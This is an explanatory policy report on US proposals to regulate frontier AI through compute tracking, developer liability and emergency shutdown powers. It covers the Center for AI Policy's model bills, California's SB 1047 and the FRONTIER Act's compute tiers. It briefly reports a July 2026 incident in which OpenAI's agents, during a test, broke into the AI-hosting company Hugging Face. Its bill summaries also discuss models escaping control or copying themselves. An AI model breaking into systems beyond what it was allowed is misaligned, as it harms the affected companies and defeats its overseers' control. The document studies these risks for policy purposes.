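# Compute tracking, liability and emergency powers: proposals for regulating frontier AI in the United States

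## The three measures and the terms they rest on

Advocacy groups and members of Congress in the United States have proposed three legal measures against catastrophic harm from frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Compute tracking would keep count of the chips that train these models, liability would make developers pay for damage their models cause, and emergency powers would let the government stop a model in an emergency. Several federal bills of 2026 contain at least one of these measures, but none of the main bills had become law by early December 2026.

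The proposals respond to a problem of knowledge and a problem of money. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train frontier models, test them privately and largely choose which results to publish. Outsiders see little of this work and may see less in future. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful because people understand less about why the models act as they do. The July 2026 incident that prompted several of the bills, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

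A court can order a company to pay any sum, but the company can pay only what it owns and what its insurers cover. Google could absorb a billion-dollar judgment, roughly the threshold for a catastrophic loss in American frontier AI bills. No developer could pay for a pandemic that killed millions. People can only guess at the likelihood of a loss on that scale. AP reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

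### Before, during and after

Compute tracking applies before harm occurs. A tracking law requires chip sellers, data-centre owners or developers to record or report who holds AI chips, where the chips are, who rents them or what large training runs they are used for. Tracking does not prevent harm by itself, but officials can use the information to learn where someone could be training a dangerous model and whom to ask.

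An emergency order requires a developer to restrict, suspend or shut down a model when harm is imminent. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* from WLRN, a Florida public broadcaster. An order has little effect if the developer can't carry it out, so the AI Kill Switch Act, which two other House members introduced on the same day, would require companies to maintain ways of shutting their systems down.

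Liability acts after harm. The injured party sues, and a court decides whether the developer must pay and how much.

This timetable slightly oversimplifies liability. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts interventions into those that prevent harm and those that respond to it, and puts liability in both groups. Courts award compensation after the harm, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them now. Liability may therefore affect a developer's behavior years before a court acts, provided the developer thinks that a lawsuit would succeed and that it would still have something to lose.

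Prevention is most valuable where a harm moves fast or cannot be undone. A cyberattack on a power grid, for example, may be over before any court has opened a case. But lawmakers who want to prevent a harm have to predict it, and because AI has so many uses, they can easily restrict too much. Waiting lets them learn from what actually goes wrong, but only after people have been harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein also point out that developers bear the initial cost of preventive rules and usually pass it on to customers, whereas under liability the victims bear the loss until a slow and uncertain legal process compensates them. They expect that a workable regime will need some of both. The case for combining them looks even stronger for catastrophes, since money cannot reverse mass deaths and the defendant may not have enough to pay the damages.

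### Compute, and why chips are easier to count than software

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI model. Training means passing huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Engineers measure the total arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP). Thousands of specialised chips work together in data centres to do this arithmetic.

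Developers need compute, data and algorithms. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest of the three for government to control, mostly for physical reasons. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset or algorithm can copy and share it at almost no cost, even after the original host has deleted it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is in one place and performs a limited number of operations per second, and while one customer uses that capacity nobody else can. Whoever holds the chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable.

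Chips are also measurable. An official who knows the number and type of a company's chips, and how fast the connections between them are, can estimate how large a model the company could train. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, housed in buildings with heavy cooling and power supply. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the largest class, above 100 megawatts, in 2023. That count is now out of date, but the physical constraints still apply.

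Advanced chips also come from few suppliers, so a government that wants records of them can begin with a few firms' sales ledgers. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use to print them.

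A chip count measures computing capacity, which is only a proxy for danger. The same hardware can be used for medical research or weapons design, and better algorithms can allow a smaller cluster to train a model with dangerous abilities. A finished model is also software, so individual copies can run on comparatively few chips, and thieves can take the weights without physical access to the hardware. Tracking therefore works best for overseeing large training runs, and much less well for overseeing what happens to a model after someone has copied it.

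### What a tort claim is

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured party can sue. Common examples involve car accidents, botched operations and defective ladders. The person suing must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care and failed in it, that the failure caused the injury, and that there was a real loss. If the claim succeeds, the court awards money damages, not a prison sentence. No regulator needs to be involved. Most tort law in the United States is state law, which judges have developed case by case and legislatures can change.

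Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the hospital has to turn patients away. To recover its losses from the developer, the hospital would have to show that the developer's model carried out the break-in, that a careful developer would have acted differently, and that this would have prevented the break-in. It might find that a customer had given the agent its instructions, or that a third company had removed the safeguards. Tort lawyers often try to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein use the example of false medical advice from a chatbot to show how open to dispute that choice can be. The developer, the company deploying the chatbot, the platform that spread the answer and the user who trusted it could each have prevented the harm at some cost. Enforcement also requires a defendant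 whom a court can reach, which rules out an anonymous hacker abroad.

Liability bills change parts of this claim. A legislature can define the duty, remove the requirement to prove carelessness, or specify in advance which company is liable for the loss. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to write a duty of care for AI firms into federal law, in the same draft that would let the government block unsafe models.

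### Statutes, rules and executive orders

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. An agency rule is a binding regulation from a body such as the Department of Commerce. The agency needs authority from a statute to issue a rule, and ordinarily has to publish a proposal and take public comments first. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote, but the president can use only powers that the Constitution or a statute gives, and a successor can cancel the order by signing another.

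President Biden introduced a form of compute tracking by executive order in October 2023. The order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and capacity to the government. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring regular reports on frontier AI development. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Curl and Rozenshtein still listed the rule as only a proposal in March 2026. Sponsors who want a duty to outlast one administration therefore have good reason to seek a statute. Sponsors of liability have little choice but to seek one, because a president cannot create a new right to sue private companies by executive order.

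A federal statute usually begins as a draft that a member's staff, sometimes with an outside group, writes and circulates for comment. The member introduces it in the House or Senate, where it gets a number and goes to one or more committees. A committee can hold hearings, amend the bill in a session called a markup, and vote to send it on, or it can do nothing, which is how most bills end. The chamber's leaders then decide whether the bill reaches the floor, where all members can debate and vote on it. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

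The frontier AI bills of 2026 had not got far in this process. By mid-September, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, four months after its introduction. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the new Congress in January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democrats in the Senate, four short of the sixty votes needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can still veto bills. Some sponsors prefer to attach their text to a bill that Congress passes every year. In November, supporters of tighter chip controls were trying to add theirs to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

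### Licensing, safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

Three other approaches appear in the same debates, and sometimes in the same bills. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a regime for advanced models. Under emergency powers, by contrast, the developer may go ahead until the government steps in. A licensing office therefore has to examine every covered model, while an office with emergency powers has to examine only those that give cause for alarm, though it may not learn of them in time.

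A published safety framework is a developer's own account of how it will assess and reduce severe risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish one and to report critical safety incidents. Developers that do not comply face civil penalties, but these do not compensate victims, and the act gives officials no power to shut down a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that modest state bills that mirror what companies already do have become law, while the most demanding bills have failed.

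Under voluntary commitments, even publishing is up to the company. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed what AP describes as a voluntary accord with Trump, which relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The distinction between voluntary and mandatory can blur in practice. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the White House had set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December to hire their outside auditors, though the deadline did not make the commitment law. An executive order does not always impose a duty on developers either. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for developers to show the government new models before release, but it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

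### Who takes part

Safety advocates supply many of the ideas behind these proposals and some of the pressure for them, but they do not all want the same thing. Purser's institute asks for audits, and the AI Policy Network endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act in a statement from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor. A newer group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development.

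China hawks, lawmakers who put rivalry with Beijing first, approach compute tracking through export control. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* highlights two Republican committee chairmen. Brian Mast introduced a bill for congressional review of licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and John Moolenaar pressed the Commerce Department over chips that had reportedly reached the Chinese military. The hawks' bills may produce records that a safety regulator could use, whatever their sponsors intended.

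Liability and emergency orders would bind the developers, which also help write policy. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. Nvidia matters most among chipmakers because it is the dominant designer and the subject of the congressional inquiries into chip sales that began in November 2026. Lau and colleagues write that, before its chief executive's testimony, the company announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

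The critics include civil-liberties groups, which worry about what the state may monitor and shut down. They also include the open-source community, meaning researchers and companies that publish model weights for anyone to download and cannot shut down the copies other people run.

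## Draft laws that combined all three measures

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group started in June 2023, tried to combine compute tracking, liability and emergency powers in a single federal law. In its launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the group wrote that it wanted to build "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. It had already proposed a federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. It also wanted strict liability for extreme harm, so that a developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. The group turned these ideas into two model bills, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 and the Responsible AI Act of 2025. Model bills are full legislative texts that outside groups write for lawmakers to adopt in whole or part.

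The drafters expected the measures to support one another. If officials decided tomorrow to halt advanced AI research, they would not know who owned the chips or who was leasing the data centres, and the drafters estimated that it would take at least several months before anyone could tell a company to stop. Tracking chips is therefore partly meant to prepare for emergency orders. An agency will always know less about a model than the company that trained it, so liability would give the company a reason to act on what it knows, even after it had obtained a permit.

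On 11 March 2024, the Center for AI Policy wrote in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) that the text of its bill corresponded to "Line of Effort 4" of an Action Plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI. That line of effort was a new AI regulator with a legal liability framework. The other four concerned interim safeguards, government preparedness, safety research and international law. Gladstone had approached more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI labs, and its report ran to 284 pages. The center praised the plan but did not endorse every suggestion in it. When the center formally announced the bill on 9 April, the introduction in its *Model Legislation* (2024) no longer mentioned Gladstone.

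### Four tiers and four permits

In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the 2024 bill section by section. He favours regulating frontier AI and liked much of the draft, so his objections are more telling than those of people who oppose any such law.

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. To attract technical staff, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay many of them 150 per cent of the normal base salary.

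The draft law would have sorted AI systems into four tiers. A system that took less than 10^24 operations in its final training run started in the low-concern tier and faced no restrictions. Above that figure, it was of medium concern, and the developer had to register the training plan in advance, stating who was training the system, for what purpose, where, on which cloud services and with what maximum amount of compute. The developer then had to test the system every month. If it scored 80 per cent on any of a set of benchmarks for dangerous abilities, it moved to the high-concern tier, and the developer had to stop training and report the result. That tier also included any system at or very near the frontier, on the ground that nobody yet fully understood the threats from such systems.

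Mowshowitz thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. California's SB 1047, from the same year, started at 10^26, a hundred times higher. He also found it strange that developers would have to state a system's final benchmark scores before training it.

A developer with a high-concern system needed separate permits for its hardware, training run, possession of the weights and deployment of the finished model. It had to apply again if it substantially expanded its cluster or added features not mentioned in its training permit. Makers of specialised tools such as fraud detectors or weather forecasters could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Existing systems were exempt.

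Three officials called AI Judges, chosen at random for each case, would have decided each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. They would have scored training permit applications on considerations that included the developer's prediction of how the system's abilities would grow, its plan for halting if the prediction proved wrong, and its protection against the model escaping during training. For deployment, the considerations included evidence that the model reliably behaved as intended, the developer's ability to monitor it and shut it down, and the danger that the model could copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon. The judges could attach conditions to a permit, including outside audits, limits on compute and compulsory insurance. Applicants could challenge a decision before an appeals board and then in court.

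The scoring worried Mowshowitz more than the permits themselves. A company might spend enormous sums preparing a model without knowing what score would suffice, and the judges could count its "reputation" for or against it. He saw that officials could use this to favour established firms or refuse a permit to someone the administration disliked. Yet he accepted the case for discretion, because developers would game fixed rules, which would therefore have to be much stricter. He would have turned more of the considerations into firm requirements. That seems better, at least for matters an inspector can check, such as protection against theft.

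Mowshowitz also objected that the bill gave applicants repeated chances to appeal. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but he thought wrongly approving a model that could cause a catastrophe was worse than wrongly rejecting it. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, was more satisfied, partly because a second senior official would have had legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough.

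The draft did not yet define the top tier, for systems of extremely high concern. The agency had 12 months to write a definition and 30 months to set deployment requirements, considering factors such as whether a system was mathematically proven safe and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected that no such system could pass, which would make the tier in effect a ban, with Congress leaving the agency to decide its scope.

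### Chips, damages and emergencies in 2024

The 2024 bill would have tracked compute in two ways. To get a hardware permit, owners of large clusters would have had to show that they checked their customers' identities and protected the chips against hackers and thieves. A separate section provided for tracking "high performance" AI hardware, a term that Mowshowitz wanted the drafters to define more precisely. Officials could also have compared the locations in developers' registered training plans with what the chip owners reported.

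Robins pointed out that developers may learn to train a frontier model across many scattered machines without assembling a large cluster, in which case a register of clusters would miss them. Mowshowitz replied that distributed training would probably remain inefficient at dangerous scales for some time. Tracking would therefore work only for a limited time, which is a weakness in the bill because everything else in it relies on tracking.

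The drafters included nearly every liability measure available to them. Developers would have owed a duty of care and faced strict liability, with an exception for honest errors. Liability would have been joint and several, so an injured party could have recovered the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. Private parties and public authorities could have sued, and courts could have added punitive damages. A developer could not have avoided liability by showing that it had published the model openly or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misbehaviour. Mowshowitz supported strict liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far, and he expected the drafters to compromise.

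The bill also set criminal penalties of 10 to 25 years in prison for defying an emergency order, training a system after the agency had refused a permit, or knowingly lying in an application. Training a system without ever applying for a permit was only a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz noted that this gives a reckless developer a reason not to apply.

The president could have declared an emergency of up to a year over a national-security risk from AI, and extending it would have required the consent of Congress. During the emergency, the government could have suspended permits, halted work on frontier AI, required safety precautions, seized model weights, restricted access to hardware or imposed a general moratorium. It could also have taken any other action consistent with the act that the agency head "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major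 security risk".

Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers, because a government that can set the law aside in an emergency has a reason to create emergencies. But he saw no alternative, because asking Congress for a new law would take too long if a president believed that a model was about to cause a disaster. Mowshowitz thought it better to write the power into law than to let presidents improvise. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, similarly argued that emergency powers would help with disasters that unfold over days or weeks, when officials without clear authority might hesitate too long or overreact, for example by nationalising the whole industry. Faster disasters, he argued, would be over before any government could react, and slower ones would leave time for ordinary legislation.

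These arguments justify a power to stop a dangerous project quickly, but not one that lets a single official halt an entire industry for a year, since Congress can meet and vote far sooner. A shorter first period would have allowed equally quick action, with an earlier check on it.

### The opponents' case

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". American courts strongly disfavor prior restraint, in which the government decides in advance what people may publish. The objection is strongest against the permits for training and deployment, and it depends on treating software as speech. Mowshowitz complained that critics at Cato call almost every such bill unconstitutional. That may be true, but it does not settle whether this one was.

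Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the draft the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. He objected most to its section on how the agency would make rules. Under the Congressional Review Act, major rules usually wait 60 days before taking effect so that Congress can reject them, and an agency may not reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form. The draft would have let the agency skip the wait where delay posed a major security risk, and would have treated a new rule as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20 per cent. If Congress rejected a rule for models above 10^26 operations, the agency could therefore have issued a stricter one for models above 8×10^25. Mowshowitz conceded the point and wanted this provision removed.

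He defended most of the rest of the section. One paragraph stated that Congress meant to give the agency broad authority. The drafters were anticipating the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court strikes down agency decisions of great importance unless Congress has clearly authorised them. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring rule, another paragraph let a judge set the change aside only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its powers. Even Mowshowitz was uneasy that, in practice, a company would have had to prove its technology was safe to overturn a rule that classified it as dangerous.

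Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, attacked the severability clause, which determines what happens to the rest of a statute if a court strikes down one provision. The drafters wanted courts to amend an unconstitutional provision so that it still reduced risk as far as the Constitution allowed. Mittelsteadt thought this amounted to declaring AI too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought the clause was good law because judges would be carrying out Congress's intent, though he acknowledged that the American system does not normally work that way. Federal courts generally refuse to rewrite statutes, so the clause would probably have had little effect except to give opponents language to quote against the bill.

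Jeremiah Johnson dismissed the whole draft as incompetent. To check this, Mowshowitz asked an acquaintance with long experience of political work outside AI. The acquaintance found the bill professionally drafted but thought creating a new agency would be a serious mistake, since an existing department already has investigators, lawyers and offices. Mowshowitz left open whether it was a mistake, because a new agency might move faster and attract better engineers.

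Models with published weights would have done poorly under the deployment criteria, because their developers can neither monitor the copies nor stop users from removing the safeguards. By Mowshowitz's count, such a model would fail five of the eight considerations. The drafters nevertheless told the agency to weigh the benefits of open development and forbade automatic refusals. When readers of an earlier version complained that its definitions were too broad, the drafters said they wanted to stop open-source developers from pushing the frontier further, not to recall models already in circulation. They added that a wide definition determined only which systems the agency had authority over, not which ones it would restrict, an answer that will reassure only those who trust the agency.

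Other opponents argued that American rules would help China. Green-Lowe replied that better security and customer checks would slow the leak of American technology, and that a three-week delay for extra testing was unlikely to end the United States' lead. His reply fits the later bill better than the 2024 bill, which gave its judges 60 days for each application and required a developer to get four permits.

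### The 2025 bill: auditors first

The center published its second model bill in April 2025, three months after Donald Trump returned to office. The drafters wanted a version that Republicans could support, so they relied more on private auditors and less on a large bureaucracy. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), a developer would have to hire independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

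Some developers already hired outside evaluators voluntarily, but evaluators whom a company can dismiss have little bargaining power. The drafters complained that companies often gave evaluators only a preview version of a model and too little time to test it. A legal duty would strengthen the auditor's position, and the agency's power to block a release would give the company a reason to take the findings seriously. As in financial auditing, however, auditors who depend on their clients for business would have a reason to please them. Much would therefore depend on whether the agency had enough skilled staff to recognise a poor audit.

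An audit before deployment can also come too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The 2024 bill involved a lot of paperwork, but it required a permit before training started.

The new bill covered far fewer companies because it exempted makers of narrow AI systems and any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. The drafters also kept the tracking duties light. The largest data centres would have had to meet minimum standards of physical and digital security and check their customers' identities. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have had to file reports, which government analysts would have used to learn who was accumulating chips and to spot sudden changes in the market. The Chip Security Act, a separate proposal in Congress, deals more narrowly with the location of exported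 chips.

The liability rules became more selective. Model developers, makers of add-on software and users who together caused a catastrophe would have been jointly and severally liable, so a developer could not shift the blame to a partner with no money. The federal government could have sued on the public's behalf, but private groups could have sued only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. A hospital that lost $20 million when an AI agent disabled its computers would have had no claim under this provision unless it joined with others whose losses brought the total to $1 billion.

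The center described the new emergency powers as carefully limited. Officials could intervene when an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control, and the bill provided compensation for innocent parties. Compensation matters because a shutdown order can harm uninvolved users, such as a clinic that schedules appointments with the suspended model. It may also make officials more willing to act early, when the evidence is still uncertain.

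### What became of the center and its text

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), published with a policy brief and a cost estimate, called the bill ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum that would give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival". The center invited lawmakers to use any part of the bill, with or without credit. It also offered three smaller proposals, on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier AI, none of which was a compute register, a liability rule or an emergency power.

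By spring 2025 the Center for AI Policy had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, but neither of its model bills had found a sponsor willing to champion it publicly. Its clearest successes were amendments to other people's bills. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former staff member's account, reports that three offices accepted the center's suggested edits, which included widening a safety office's powers and protecting its officials' financial independence. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the center would not name the offices. None of the three bills became law.

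Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues published a separate framework in April 2024 and turned it into a bill that December, covering advanced models, chips and cloud providers. In the bill, the sponsors cited 2023 testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. Green-Lowe complained that the sponsors dealt only with people misusing AI to make weapons of mass destruction and ignored the possibility that a system might escape its developers' control.

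The Center for AI Policy ran out of money soon after publishing its second bill. It announced on its *Donate* page that it had ceased most operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. A small reserve paid for confidential reviews of federal bills and for a network of volunteers. To restart, it would have needed about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000. The former staff member partly blames the group itself, which had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members to disagreements over strategy. But he also blames donors, who in his view held advocacy to too high a standard and preferred to pay for research. He estimates that less than 3 per cent of the money for AI safety went to advocacy.

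After the closure, he knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comprehensive bill of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, has written model bills. Some of the center's ideas also appear in the FRONTIER Act of 2026. Under that bill, private verifiers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The similarity suggests that the bill may draw on the center's text but does not prove it, because independent auditors and emergency orders were common ideas by then.

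### California's SB 1047

A milder combination got much further in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. It also covered versions that someone had fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency could have revised the computing thresholds after 2027 but not the dollar figures, so no official could have extended the law to cheaper models.

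The bill combined the three measures without creating a licensing office. The owner of a computing cluster had to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, record the customer's purpose and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. The developer had to be able to shut the model down fully before training began, and had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could sue, but private victims gained no new right to do so. Penalties were capped at 10 per cent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

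SB 1047 required a shutdown capability but gave no official a special power to order its use, so the attorney general would have had to ask a court. Critics nevertheless attacked the bill as a "kill switch" law that would outlaw open models. In an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, staff replied that downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch. The developer's duty covered only the copies under its own control. Staff also rejected the charge that the bill set up a licensing regime or banned models above a certain size, and called its risk assessments the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

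Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could prove just as dangerous, and that it might therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, though he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

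Newsom's point about size is serious because training compute is only a proxy for danger. The center's 2024 bill partly addressed it by moving a model into a stricter tier when tests revealed dangerous abilities, but this would have required monitoring many more developers. The objection applies more strongly to the center's 2025 bill, with its $1 billion threshold, than to SB 1047. Newsom's point about context is weaker for the harms that Wiener had in mind. A model that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous wherever a company deploys it, whereas the risk from AI that approves loans depends on how a bank uses it.

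A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which dropped the customer checks, the shutdown requirement and the liability for critical harm.

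## Which developers and models the bills cover

Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, applies to any law that has to define in advance whom it covers. Two federal bills from July 2026 that would let the government stop a model define their coverage differently. The FRONTIER Act starts from the amount of computation a developer has used in training, while the AI Kill Switch Act starts from the market price of that computation and adds a test of the system's revenue. A laboratory with a dangerous model can therefore be covered by only one of the bills.

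### What lawmakers can measure

Lawmakers can define coverage by model, by company or by both. They can judge a model by the number of operations used to train it, the cost of those operations, or its capabilities. They usually judge a company by its revenue or its spending on AI development. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would instead use the company's value. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, though her framework does not yet define "AI company".

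Training operations and training cost are proxies for capability, because models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable. A capability test measures danger more directly, but someone has to design and run it, and it can't be run until training is under way. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft used benchmark scores to move models between tiers, but neither July bill does.

Revenue and spending are poor measures of danger. Sponsors use them mainly to spare smaller companies the cost of compliance. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

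### From operations to dollars

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count in this calculation.

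A model with 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, slightly more than the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. Training it on a fifth less text would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and the model would probably be almost as capable.

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. If the main run uses 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning uses another 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A law with a threshold of 10^26 that counted only the main run would not cover this model.

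If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100, then 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish in 29 days. The cost depends on both the assumed speed and the rental price, and would double at $4 an hour.

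The AI Kill Switch Act sets its compute threshold at $100 million, which buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations on the same assumptions. The dollar test is therefore the stricter of the two today, but it would not be for long if prices fell.

| Price of a chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
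| $0.20 | $14 million | 7.2 × 10^26 |

The compute and cost thresholds coincide when renting a chip costs about $1.44 an hour. As the price falls below that, the compute threshold covers increasingly cheap projects, while the cost threshold exempts increasingly large models. Faster chips at the same rent have the same effect, and a chip shortage that raised rents would reverse it.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

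The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a single compute threshold and sorts the developers above it by financial criteria. The draft gives the threshold as "10✖26" operations, which taken literally is 260. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, gives the intended figure, 10^26.

| Tier | Compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
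|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Same | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register |
| Very large | Same | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

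A developer in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it. To enter the large or very large tier, a developer must meet both the revenue test and the AI spending test, which include its affiliates' figures. The calculation covers the previous 36 months and must be repeated on the first day of each month. AI spending includes training, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. An emergency order, the bill's strongest power, can apply to any frontier developer, including one in the lowest tier.

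The compute total includes the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to an earlier model. SB 1047 had a separate, lower threshold for fine-tuned versions, but the FRONTIER Act has none. If a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it, the adapted model is still above 10^26. It is debatable whether the start-up has "trained" a frontier model and so owes the base-tier duties.

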